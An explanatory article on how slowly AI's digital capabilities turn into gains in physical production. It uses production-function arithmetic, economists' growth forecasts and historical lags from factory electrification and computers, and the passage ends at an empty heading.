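# The lag between digital AI and physical production, and what it does to economic forecasts

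## What the lag between digital AI and physical production is

Artificial intelligence (AI) that works on a screen, by writing software, proving theorems or drafting designs, has improved much faster than the factories, machines, power lines and working habits that turn a design into goods. The diffusion lag is the time between a technology being able to do something and its widespread productive use. For AI, the lag matters most in physical production, which is work that needs a body or a machine in a particular place, such as making, moving, building or repairing things, or caring for people in person. In *AI and Economic Growth*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) recalls that electricity and computers took decades to raise output, partly because firms had to redesign their factories and organisations around them. Anyone forecasting AI's effect on an economy has to assume a length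 for the lag, and two forecasters who agree about AI itself can make very different forecasts because they assume different lags.

By late 2026 the gap was easy to see. AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has settled famous mathematical questions that had been open for decades. The economics writer Noah Smith contrasted such advances with everyday life in *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, a July 2026 essay in his newsletter Noahpinion. An AI model had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra, but people still drove to work, sat at a computer and collected a paycheck, and long-distance trucking employed slightly more people than a decade before. American productivity statistics are consistent with this contrast. The Bureau of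 Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.4 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, close to the average annual growth since 1947, while output per hour in manufacturing was 0.1 per cent lower. But factories had barely raised their output per hour since 2007, so the manufacturing figure is weak evidence about AI either way.

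### From a design to a statistic

Suppose an AI model finds a better way to cast aluminium suspension parts at a plant that supplies carmakers. The metal cools faster, so each casting machine can make ten per cent more good parts an hour. The idea would still have to pass through several ordinary stages before it produced an economic gain. The paper *AI as Normal Technology* describes a shorter version of this sequence, from capabilities to products, early adoption and later adaptation.

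At first, there is only the model's capability to produce the design. Everyone with access to the model gains this capability on the same day, because copying software costs almost nothing (though running it still takes chips and electricity). The capability becomes a product when somebody builds a program that uses the model to read the plant's drawings, take in temperatures from its sensors and return settings that an engineer can check. Building this program takes real work the first time but almost none the second time. Narayanan stresses that the gap between capability and product is wide, and warns that testing a model does not reveal whether the products built on it are useful.

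Adoption comes next. Installing the program may take an afternoon, but agreeing on a budget, deciding who is responsible for a bad batch and training the engineers take longer. The pace varies widely between fields. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release, while medical systems that match human diagnosis in research settings often need three to five more years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training.

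Then people have to change how they work. If parts come out faster, the inspectors, forklift drivers and maintenance crew must keep up, and the operators' old tricks for recognising a good pour may stop working. Much of this know-how is not written down, so an AI could not learn it by reading every manual. Smith gives the example of Zeiss, the German firm that makes mirrors for the most advanced chipmaking machines. Its skill consists of a vast number of small techniques spread over many employees, who do not always notice that they are using them. Smith thinks AI could build up this knowledge faster than people have if plants fitted sensors everywhere and let the software propose one small experiment after another, though somebody would still have to run those experiments on real metal.

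The new process also needs equipment. A toolmaker cuts new steel moulds, and the plant stops production while fitters install them and their cooling lines. Trial castings follow, and the carmaker will want to test them before it accepts a shipment. Better software helps here only indirectly. *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, by Körding and Marinescu, points out that smarter controllers can optimise a production line, but the robots and assembly machines on it improve much more slowly. It also reports that manufacturing construction projects worth more than $100 million take 25.6 months on average. A large new plant built for the process would be such a project, while fitting new moulds in an existing hall should take far less time.

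The plant ships more parts only at this point, and even then the gain may not extend beyond the plant. A carmaker that cannot get more wiring or seats has no use for more suspension parts. Economists call the scarce input a weak link. The casting plant would then benefit by running its machines for fewer hours, which is worth something but less than ten per cent more cars.

Last, statisticians have to measure the gain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that output per hour outside farming had grown at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, then raised the figure to 4.9 in December. For manufacturing, it changed a 0.3 per cent rise to a 0.5 per cent fall. In November, the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* had put growth over the whole year at 2.1 per cent, and the December release raised this to 2.4. That release also included revised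 benchmark data on factory output for 2022 and 2023, which the bureau had published only that November, so a change in factory production in 2023 could still alter the official record three years later.

If the same company owns nine more plants, the design and the program can reach all nine within a minute, but each plant needs its own moulds, cooling lines, trial castings and training. Jones makes the general point that one new idea can make any number of workers more productive, while equipping a million workers with computers takes a million computers. Lessons from the first plant carry over, so the tenth installation should go more smoothly. A firm in a hurry can also order moulds before it has finished training anyone. Because the stages overlap, a forecaster who adds up their lengths will overestimate the lag.

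### Growth, level gains and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, and its growth rate is the percentage increase in that value after inflation. GDP per person is a rough measure of living standards. The usual benchmark for rich countries is growth in income per person of about 2 per cent a year, which doubles income in 35 years. Jones shows that American income per person has stayed close to that trend for 150 years. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* reports that trend growth in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3 per cent.

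Electricity, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during those 150 years, and none of them changed the growth rate for long. One explanation Jones offers is that new ideas keep getting harder to find, so each great technology made up for the fading effect of the one before. If he is right, AI might keep growth at 2 per cent when it would otherwise have slowed, so a forecast of unchanged growth does not imply that AI has no effect.

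The casting plant's ten per cent is a level gain, meaning that output rises once and then grows at its old rate. A lasting rise in the growth rate is far bigger because it compounds every year, but the two look alike while a level gain is still arriving. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by Timothy Taylor, reports an illustrative calculation from Jones's latest essay on AI, which was published in the journal where Taylor is managing editor. In the calculation, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP ends up 19 per cent higher. Taylor expects changes of this size to take a few decades. If the 19 per cent came evenly over twenty years, it would add about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth. With underlying growth of 2 per cent, an observer in year ten would see growth of nearly 3 per cent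 and could not tell from that figure alone that it would fall back to 2 after year twenty.

Forecasts also differ in what they measure. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, so it excludes gains that come simply from buying more machines. If the casting plant makes ten per cent more parts in the same hours, its labour productivity rises by ten per cent. If new moulds and cooling lines raised its combined inputs by four per cent, its TFP rises by a little under six per cent. For the American private economy outside farming, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that in 2025 output grew 2.6 per cent, combined inputs 1.7 per cent and TFP 0.8 per cent, with the figures rounded. Since 1987 TFP has grown by 0.9 per cent a year and labour productivity by 2.0 per cent.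 Most of the difference comes from more equipment per hour of work, and the rest from a more skilled workforce. An extra half a percentage point a year from AI would therefore increase the growth rate of TFP by more than half, and that of labour productivity by a quarter.

### Delay, slow spread and ceiling

People who say the physical world will hold AI back may mean three different things. A delay makes the gain start later, as when the plant has to wait for its moulds before it gets the full ten per cent. A slow spread makes the gain arrive over more years, as when each firm in the industry changes its process only once its old machines wear out. A ceiling makes the gain permanently smaller.

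The Gradient illustrates a ceiling on growth with an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. AI makes writing a hundred times faster but does nothing for construction, and the economy only doubles in size. This result holds if half of all labour went into each at the start and people want the two in fixed proportion. Nearly all the writers can then move to construction, but that only doubles the number of builders, and further improvements in writing can't double it again.

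The table shows what happens to a hypothetical gain of 20 per cent under each assumption. The gain arrives evenly over ten years unless otherwise stated in the row.

| Extra output, per cent | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Delay of five years | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Slow spread, over thirty years | 3.3 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 20 |
| Ceiling at 5 per cent | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

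The delay looks worst in year five, when there is no gain to measure, but it does the least damage in the long run. Slow spread and ceiling are hard to tell apart for the first ten years, but by year thirty, one gain is four times the other. A few years of disappointing statistics are compatible with every row except the first, so we need to know something about the cause to tell which row describes the economy.

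Causes can also change. If robots learned to do physical work, the ceiling that such work puts on screen-bound AI would rise, so someone who expects those robots within ten years will call the same obstacle a delay. Much of the argument about AI and growth is over whether the obstacles are ceilings or delays. Smith quotes one explanation of each kind for the quiet of 2026. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames governance and other frictions, which time or reform could remove. The AI researcher François Chollet suspects that intelligence has diminishing returns, which would be a ceiling even if robots were plentiful. Smith thinks Chollet may be right about individual minds but still expects that machines could bring huge productivity gains, because a society can keep building more data centres and robots in a way that it cannot produce more people.

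### The two camps

Many economists expect AI to add to growth slowly and modestly, roughly as earlier technologies did. Many AI researchers expect it to take over research and physical work as well, so that robots and factories multiply and growth rises above its historical range. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews a wide range of estimates. At the low end, Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth. At the high end, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly substitute for human labour.

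Acemoglu's figure amounts to 0.7 per cent over a decade. One year of that is smaller than the revision the Bureau of Labor Statistics made to one annual productivity figure in December 2026. Explosive growth usually means growth of 20 to 30 per cent a year or more. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely. Explosive growth is science fiction* quotes the economist Matt Clancy, who says ten years at 20 per cent would bring about 90 years of progress at the usual rate, enough to go from covered wagons to rockets. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to the weight economists give to weak links.

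The camps do not divide neatly by profession. Sixteen Nobel laureates joined leading economists and AI researchers in the statement behind the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which warns of a transformation larger and far faster than the Industrial Revolution. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) shares views with both camps. He thinks it distinctly possible that growth will accelerate, but expects weak links to delay the large gains until automation has removed the vast majority of them.

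To find the source of the disagreement, Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI professionals and experienced forecasters between October 2025 and February 2026 to forecast growth under several scenarios for AI capability in 2030. They told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely it was used. In the fastest scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Under that scenario, the median economist expected GDP growth of 3.5 per cent a year in the late 2040s and the median AI expert expected 5.3 per cent, though forecasts differed more within each group than between them. The experts disagreed about long-run outcomes mostly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. The rapid progress of 2026 may therefore not have brought the two sides much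 closer.

They disagree partly about whether past lags are a guide at all. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the *slow diffusion* position as the view that approval, liability, reorganisation and infrastructure will delay adoption however capable AI becomes. The reply is that sufficiently advanced AI could work on its own deployment problems, which no earlier technology could do. The casting plant suggests that AI could remove only some of the delay today. It could schedule the shutdown, write the training material and draft the carmaker's approval papers within a day, but the plant would still have to wait for its moulds.

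## Calculating how far physical work limits the gain from AI

The casting plant had to wait for its moulds however quickly AI designed them. Economists estimate the effect of such physical limits on a whole economy with a short formula for how much output would rise if AI did one group of tasks perfectly and for free while all other work stayed as it is. The formula uses the cost share (s), which is the fraction of total spending that goes to those tasks today, and the elasticity of substitution (σ), which describes how easily more of one task can make up for too little of another. Statistics on pay and spending give a fair idea of s, but economists disagree about σ. If s is one third, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the estimated gain from 19 to 50 per cent.

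### Separating screen work from physical work

Finding s requires deciding which work AI can do without a body. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) divide production into an intelligence sector and a physical sector. Intelligence tasks are those a person can do remotely. All other tasks are physical, including some that take years of study to learn. They count surgery, live courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching as physical because the person doing the work has to be in the room.

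Most products need both kinds of work. A school needs teaching materials, which AI could improve, but also a teacher who can keep order and notice when a child is confused. Kording and Marinescu point out that American school districts that taught online during the pandemic had significantly worse results than others. This is decent evidence that a video link is a poor replacement for a classroom, but weaker evidence about AI, because schools improvised those lessons in a few weeks and a good AI tutor might do better. They also give the example of a meal, which takes a cook and a recipe, and say they know of no recipe that dramatically improves how much people enjoy food.

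To indicate the size of the intelligence sector, they cite an estimate that 60 per cent of workers could telework at the height of the pandemic. That is a share of workers, but the formula requires a share of spending. About two thirds of GDP goes to labour, so if teleworkers earned the average wage, their work would account for 40 per cent of GDP. They probably earn more than average, which would raise the figure. But a job that can be done from home for a few months may still include site visits, which would lower it.

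Other economists separate cognitive from physical work differently. Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti assume that half of labour's pay is for cognitive work, which makes s one third. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, classifies whole occupations instead. It counts management, professional, sales and office jobs as cognitive, and these earn somewhat more than half of labour's pay. This group presumably includes surgeons and teachers. One third is therefore a reasonable starting value for s, but a forecaster who uses it should check whether it includes people who have to be physically present.

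### Why output stays finite

Economists define σ so that when one task becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to the others, firms use about σ per cent more of it relative to the others. If σ is 0.3 and the price of drafting contracts halves, firms order only 23 per cent more drafting, because they have little use for more contracts than they have deals to sign. Their spending on drafting falls by almost 40 per cent. When σ is below one, spending shifts towards tasks that have not become cheaper, and every task is essential.

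The constant-elasticity production function describes an economy in which σ has the same value at every scale of production. Put the tasks that AI takes over in group A and all other work in group B, and choose units so that A, B and total output Y all equal 1 today. The function is then

1/Y^k = s/A^k + (1 − s)/B^k, where k = (1 − σ)/σ.

The weights are today's cost shares because, in a competitive market, spending on a task reflects what a little more of it would add to output. Initially, one per cent more of A raises output by s per cent.

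The arithmetic is easiest at σ = 0.5, where k equals 1. Let A be all cognitive labour, with s at one third. If AI doubles the amount of cognitive work and nothing else changes, 1/Y is 1/6 + 2/3, or 5/6, and output rises by 20 per cent. If cognitive work rises tenfold, 1/Y is 1/30 + 2/3, or 0.7, and output rises by 43 per cent. As A grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero but the 2/3 for all other work remains, so output can never rise by more than 50 per cent. When σ is one or higher, this ceiling disappears, and an unlimited supply of a single task would make output unlimited.

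The next table applies the same function to other values of σ. It gives the rise in total output when only cognitive work increases.

| Amount of cognitive work | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 14% | 20% | 24% |
| Ten times today's | 19% | 43% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 19% | 50% | 238% |

If σ is 0.3, doubling cognitive work brings three quarters of all the gain that AI could ever add, so it matters little whether the next models are twice as good or a thousand times as good. If σ is 0.75, most of the gain is still to come even after a tenfold increase in cognitive work.

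Kording and Marinescu call this levelling-off intelligence saturation. In support, they cite findings that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful, that cognitive ability declines slightly among the very highest earners, and that each researcher has contributed less as the number of researchers has grown. They acknowledge that these findings concern people rather than AI. The IQ findings are weak support for the model, because having one clever person in an ordinary office is very different from having an economy in which every office can get as much expert work as it wants. The argument from complementary inputs is stronger and does not depend on how earnings vary with IQ.

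### The gain from perfect automation

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use this function to find the most that AI could add by doing a fixed group of tasks. They let A become infinite, so that s/A^k vanishes. With B still equal to 1, only 1/Y^k = 1 − s is left. Solving for Y gives output as a multiple of today's:

Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

For a small group of tasks with cost share s, the gain is roughly s × σ/(1 − σ), which equals s when σ = 0.5.

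Jones and Tonetti use software, which makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP, as their example of a small group. If AI produced unlimited software for free, GDP would rise by 0.9 per cent at σ = 0.3, by 2 per cent at σ = 0.5 and by 6 per cent at σ = 0.75. In a talk to Stanford alumni in May 2026, Jones said infinite software would make people just 2 per cent richer, the result for σ = 0.5. The cost share s is based on the publishing industry, which includes software companies but not the programmers who work for banks and carmakers. Counting them might double s, which at this size would about double the gain but still leave it small.

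The share s for all cognitive labour is one third, so 1/(1 − s) is 1.5. At σ = 0.3 the exponent is 3/7 and the formula gives 1.19 (1.18 in the paper), a gain of 19 per cent. At σ = 0.5 the gain is 50 per cent, and at σ = 0.75 output more than triples. The table below shows output as a multiple of today's and adds some larger shares, which AI could reach only by doing much physical work as well.

| Share of spending on tasks that AI does perfectly | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
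|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (cognitive labour) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Each time the share of spending on tasks that AI cannot do halves, output rises by the same factor, which is 1.35 at σ = 0.3. Automating the first half of the economy therefore raises output by 35 per cent, and so does going from 90 to 95 per cent. Most of the possible gain comes from automating the last few tasks. Expecting AI to do nine tenths of all work is therefore not enough to forecast GDP, which also depends on how long the remaining tenth stays unautomated.

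Jones and Tonetti think people may still be doing some tasks several decades from now. Their examples include teaching a kindergarten class, putting new wiring into a building under renovation, professional sport, difficult business negotiations and night-time care for people with dementia. All of these except the negotiations need a body.

The largest numbers in the table assume infinite productivity, so they are not forecasts. That assumption is a fair approximation for copying software but a poor one for robots, since each robot requires metal, motors and electricity. If machines did 95 per cent of all work with finite productivity, output would be lower than in the last row, and at σ = 0.75 it would be much lower.

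American history offers some evidence that spreading automation to new tasks matters more than improving the tasks that machines already do. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate when machines took over each of a long list of tasks, and put the automated share in private business at 33 per cent in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. They then calculated that if machines had improved just as quickly but taken on no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 per cent of TFP growth would have been lost. That figure assumes σ = 0.3, and it falls to 57 per cent at σ = 0.1. It also relies heavily on ChatGPT's dates. When Jones and Tonetti halved the estimated speed of automation, the calculated gap between machine and human productivity growth shrank from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

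### What the freed workers do

The 19 per cent figure rests on the strange assumption that when AI takes over all cognitive work, the people who used to do it, half of all labour in this example, do nothing. Jones and Tonetti state that they assume no other changes, which is reasonable for a warm-up exercise. But the figure is too low as an estimate of the ceiling on AI's contribution, because many of those people would look for other work, and some of it would be the physical work that is holding output back.

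The same function can show how much this matters. The following sum is an illustration and does not come from Jones and Tonetti. Today's spending falls into three equal parts: cognitive labour, other labour (L), and the machines and buildings that already do their own share of the tasks (K). Once AI has made cognitive work unlimited, the function is

1/Y^k = (1/3)/K^k + (1/3)/L^k, with k = 7/3 at σ = 0.3.

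If the displaced workers stay idle, K and L both equal 1, the right-hand side is 0.667 and Y is 1.19, as before. If they all move to the remaining labour tasks and are as productive there as the existing workers, L doubles. Since 2^(7/3) is about 5.04, the labour term falls from 0.333 to 0.066. The right-hand side is then 0.399, and Y is (1/0.399)^(3/7), or 1.48, a gain of 48 per cent instead of 19.

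Equal productivity is a generous assumption, but the result depends on it less than one might expect. If the newcomers are half as productive, the gain is 39 per cent. If only a quarter of them find physical work and the rest stay idle, it is still 31 per cent, because the earliest arrivals go where labour is scarcest and so help most. Even an unlimited number of workers could not lift the gain above 60 per cent, since they would share the same machines and buildings. If the stock of machines and buildings doubled along with the workforce, output would be 2.38 times today's. Most of that increase would come from construction and manufacturing, which take time.

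Jones and Tonetti include this movement of labour in their full model, where automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks and so raises output on each. Korinek and colleagues model how displaced cognitive workers search for jobs in other occupations. The search is slow because a software engineer, for example, may find it difficult to become an electrician. In their most extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Cognitive wages are 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been without AI, and wages in all other occupations are 34 per cent higher. Many people would be tempted to retrain by a pay gap that wide, but the model is optimistic about retraining because it assumes that anyone who changes occupation earns the new group's wage at once, without any loss for missing skills.

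Kording and Marinescu also let workers move freely between their two sectors. They hold the rest of the physical side fixed, and their result that extra intelligence stops adding to output applies only while the other inputs stay the same. In their baseline simulation, with a fixed stock of AI, wages rise at the start of automation because the economy produces more, and later fall as workers crowd into the physical sector. If the stock of AI instead doubles every six months, wages rise and then level off. They suggest investing in physical capital to support wages, since better-equipped physical workers produce more. This investment also raises output. Physical work therefore limits AI's contribution only for a given stock of equipment, and the limit rises as fast as people or robots can build more equipment.

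### Where the values of σ come from

Revisions to one paper show how weakly the evidence constrains σ. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti (2026) set it at 0.5, a common choice in research on automation. In slides they showed that month, they put the gain from automating all cognitive labour at 50 per cent and warned that the result was sensitive to σ. By March they had lowered σ to 0.3, and the gain fell below 20 per cent, although nothing about AI or the economy had changed. Both versions cite the same literature survey by Gechert and colleagues, but the January version takes a typical median estimate of around 0.5 from such surveys, while the March version takes a mean of 0.3 from this one.

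They may have later lowered σ again. A Bayesian Investor blog post about a later talk by Jones gives it as 0.2. This might explain the 19 per cent gain that Taylor reported in Conversable Economist for AI that replaces half of the economy's inputs, since a share of one half gives 19 per cent at σ = 0.2 but 35 per cent at σ = 0.3. If Taylor meant half of labour, however, σ = 0.3 fits the 19 per cent figure. In September, Jones and his co-authors at Anthropic's institute then went back to 0.5.

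The surveys that Jones and Tonetti rely on measure how easily capital replaces labour, which is not quite the same as σ. When wages rise, a firm can shift its spending between the tasks that machines do and the tasks that people do, and it can also hand some of the people's tasks to machines. Estimates of capital–labour substitution include both reactions, but σ covers only the shift between tasks. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the estimates as an upper limit. Recent ones run from 0.4 to 0.7, and Gechert and colleagues' mean is lower. The true value of σ could still be much lower than these estimates, and at σ = 0.1, perfect automation of cognitive labour would add only 5 per cent to GDP.

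Korinek and colleagues take their σ of 0.5 from earlier work on automation, and trace it to a study by Anders Humlum that estimated substitution across three broad groups of occupations. They note that other estimates are above one, which would mean there is no ceiling. Their σ also covers more than Jones and Tonetti's, because it includes substitution between two performances of the same task. In their model, a contract that AI reviews and a similar one that a lawyer reviews are imperfect substitutes, with the same elasticity of 0.5 as contract review and any other task. That elasticity seems low for two reviews of such similar documents.

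Kording and Marinescu borrow their value for substitution between the intelligence and physical sectors from Oberfield and Raval's estimate for labour and capital in manufacturing. Jones and Tonetti report that study's range as 0.5 to 0.7. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge the borrowing and have put an interactive version of their model online so that readers can try other values. But a machine tool and its operator are not very similar to a hospital ward and a diagnostic program. None of these papers directly estimates how well screen work can replace physical work across the economy, which is the number that matters most to this calculation.

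The evidence that σ is below one is stronger than the evidence for any particular value. Jones and Tonetti look at what happened as computing became abundant, with a chip now holding about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it. The share of income going to computers rose in the late 1990s, from around 3.7 to 4.3 per cent, but has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. Prices fell faster than use grew, as the production function predicts when σ is below one. However, these figures come from a 2024 release, so they miss most of the recent spending on AI data centres. If AI raised the share for many years, that would be evidence against a low σ.

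Weak links may also limit work that involves no factories. To release a software product, people have to decide what to build, write the code, review it, test it and fix what breaks, and AI may not speed up all of these tasks equally. As a hypothetical example, programmers with AI might write three times as much code but release only 30 per cent more software.

We could not determine σ from those two figures alone, because we would also need to know coding's share of the cost of a release. If nothing else changed, the production function would fit them equally well with σ = 0.3 and a share of 50 per cent, σ = 0.5 and 35 per cent, or σ = 0.75 and 27 per cent. Even with that share known, the estimate would be rough, because releases differ in size and some of the extra code might be worth little. Companies might also still be learning to review and test at the new pace, in which case part of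 the gap would be a delay.

### Whether the limit will loosen

Firms can rearrange more in twenty years than in two, so there is a case for using a higher σ in a long-range forecast. Kording and Marinescu observe that anyone who expects AI to raise output greatly in the very long run has to believe either that the two sectors can readily replace each other or that technology will gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones, as when a video call replaces a business trip. In Jones and Tonetti's model, by contrast, the list of tasks never changes, but people invent new ways to do them. Farmers, for example, went from tilling by hand to ploughing with an ox and then to driving a GPS-guided tractor. On this approach, a physical task that moves onto a screen becomes part of s, and σ does not change.

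Adjusting either s or σ can work, but a forecaster who raises both for the same change will count it twice. Adjusting s is usually easier because the forecaster can name the task that has moved. A rise in σ from 0.3 to 0.5 is very hard to check, and it has a larger effect on the gain from cognitive automation than a rise in s from one third to one half.

*AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how substitution between labour and AI can change with circumstances. Training or fine-tuning a model for a task costs the same however often a firm uses it, so AI has a greater advantage over workers where there is more of the task to do. The paper derives the elasticity between labour and AI from these costs instead of assuming a constant, and applies its model to computer vision. Cheaper training would let AI take over tasks in smaller businesses, which is a good reason to expect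 s to grow. But this does not show that detecting a cracked casting with a camera becomes a better substitute for replacing the mould.

Coey doubts that a model fitted to decades of past data captures what is new about AI. One of his objections is that inventors would concentrate on bottlenecks, because whoever relieves one can make a great deal of money, whereas Jones and Tonetti assume that inventors spread their efforts evenly over all tasks. Another is that in their model either a person or a machine performs each task, so better computers don't help workers with the tasks people still do. In practice, a technician may repair a casting machine faster with an AI that reads the sensor data and suggests which valve to check.

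Gains like the technician's deserve more weight than they get in the simple formula. Once A is unlimited, output is proportional to B, the amount of all other work. If AI made all the remaining work just 10 per cent more productive, the gain at σ = 0.3 would rise from 19 to 31 per cent. This small improvement would add more than half as much as perfectly automating every cognitive task. But it would have to apply to everything in B, including machines and buildings, and faster repairs do not make a furnace larger.

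Coey also proposes adding a growing stock of digital workers to the model to relieve the shortage of human labour. This eases the physical limit less than it may appear to, because digital workers can't do physical work such as changing a mould. They can multiply as fast as data centres do, but they mostly add capacity for tasks that are already abundant. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

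The Bayesian Investor blog accepts most of Jones's framework but rejects his timing. It predicts that robots will match a typical human at general physical labour around the end of this decade, and that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of Jones and Tonetti's hard-to-automate tasks economic growth requires. It argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. The blog is right that capable robots would change the result far more than the choice between σ = 0.3 and σ = 0.5, since they would push s towards one. But σ would still apply to whatever stayed scarce, and the blog also predicts that limits such as energy will remain. Suppose robots did everything except supply energy, and energy made up 5 per cent of today's spending. Even with infinitely productive robots, output would be 3.6 times today's at σ = 0.3 and 20 times at σ =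 0.5, and could then grow only as fast as the energy supply.

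## Estimating the lag from electricity, computers and driverless cars

The formula for perfect automation gives the size of a gain but not its date. To estimate the date, forecasters usually start from a base rate, meaning how long the same step took in similar cases. They usually choose electricity and computers because both are general-purpose technologies, which most of the economy uses and which bring gains only after people redesign other things around them. Jones estimates that each took about 50 years to change the economy. Such estimates depend heavily on which year is counted as the start, as the history of the electric motor shows.

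### Electric motors in American factories

In a typical factory of the early 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel powered every machine. It turned iron shafts that ran the length of each floor's ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. According to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work required. The whole network turned all day even if only a few machines were running, and a broken shaft could stop an entire room.

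Manufacturers probably began driving machinery with electric motors in 1883. For the next decade or so, most of them put a large motor where the steam engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but the work inside did not change. Any savings on energy were also small, because energy was usually 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs. Some factories later gave each group of machines its own motor and typically cut their coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, which would have lowered total costs by less than 1 per cent.

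The large gains came when manufacturers put a motor on every machine. They could then arrange the machines in the order the work was done, run cranes where the shafts had hung, and enlarge one department without stopping the others. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports in 1901 and found that output often rose by 20 to 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These reports came from early enthusiasts, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

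The table uses figures from an earlier report by the same historian, Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. The growth rates are calculated from the report's index of output per hour in manufacturing.

| Year | Electric share of factory power, per cent | Growth in output per hour over the previous ten years, per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
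| 1899 | 5 | 1.4 |
| 1909 | 25 | 1.3 |
| 1919 | 53 | 1.1 |
| 1929 | 78 | 5.6 |

Electric motors' share of factory power rose from a twentieth to more than half without any visible effect on productivity growth, which then jumped in the 1920s. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, so a few unusual industries can't explain the surge.

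Part of the delay came from the machines, which toolmakers had designed for belts. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 per cent of their models to individual motors. Cheap electricity was also slow to arrive. In 1909 most factory motors still ran on power that the factories generated themselves, and utilities became the main supplier only in the following decade. But David and Wright attribute the delay mainly to old factories that still worked and were unprofitable to replace. One shoe factory in Maine kept turning its shafts with an electric motor until 1962.

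David and Wright also doubt that electricity alone caused the surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Firms were also investing heavily in new plants. Without these conditions, the gains from electricity might have come later or more gradually, so the lag of about forty years partly reflects chance circumstances in the United States.

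The table also shows that extrapolating from early figures can overestimate how fast a technology will spread. The share of firms or machines using a new technology often follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A standard S-curve fitted to the figures for 1889 and 1899, with a ceiling of 100 per cent, gives an electric share of 48 per cent in 1909 and 95 per cent in 1919. The actual shares were 25 and 53 per cent.

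### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour had grown by only about 1.5 per cent a year since the early 1970s, while offices filled with computers. Paul David answered this puzzle, known as the Solow paradox, in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. He compared computers with electricity, about which an observer in 1900 could have made the same complaint. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* cites his evidence that about twenty years after the invention of the light bulb, only 3 per cent of American homes had electric lighting and motors supplied less than 5 per cent of factory power.

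With electricity, the productivity surge began 36 years after the first factory motor. If we count from 1951, when the first commercial computers went into use in the United States, the same lag would have put the computer surge in 1987, the year of Solow's remark. Growth in output per hour actually picked up around 1995, to nearly 3 per cent a year. An error of eight years is respectable for a forecast made about four decades ahead. But a forecaster who counted from the first microprocessor, in 1971, would have predicted a surge in 2007, after the real one had ended.

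The comparison was a worse guide to how long the gain would last. Productivity growth fell back after about ten years, whereas David and Wright say the 1920s launched an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. A base rate for the length of the lag is therefore little help in predicting the size of the gain.

The share of income spent on computers has fallen even as their use has spread, so spending is a poor measure of diffusion. If AI follows the same path, a forecaster who tracks its share of GDP could mistake falling prices for a failure to spread.

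### What the average adoption lag measures

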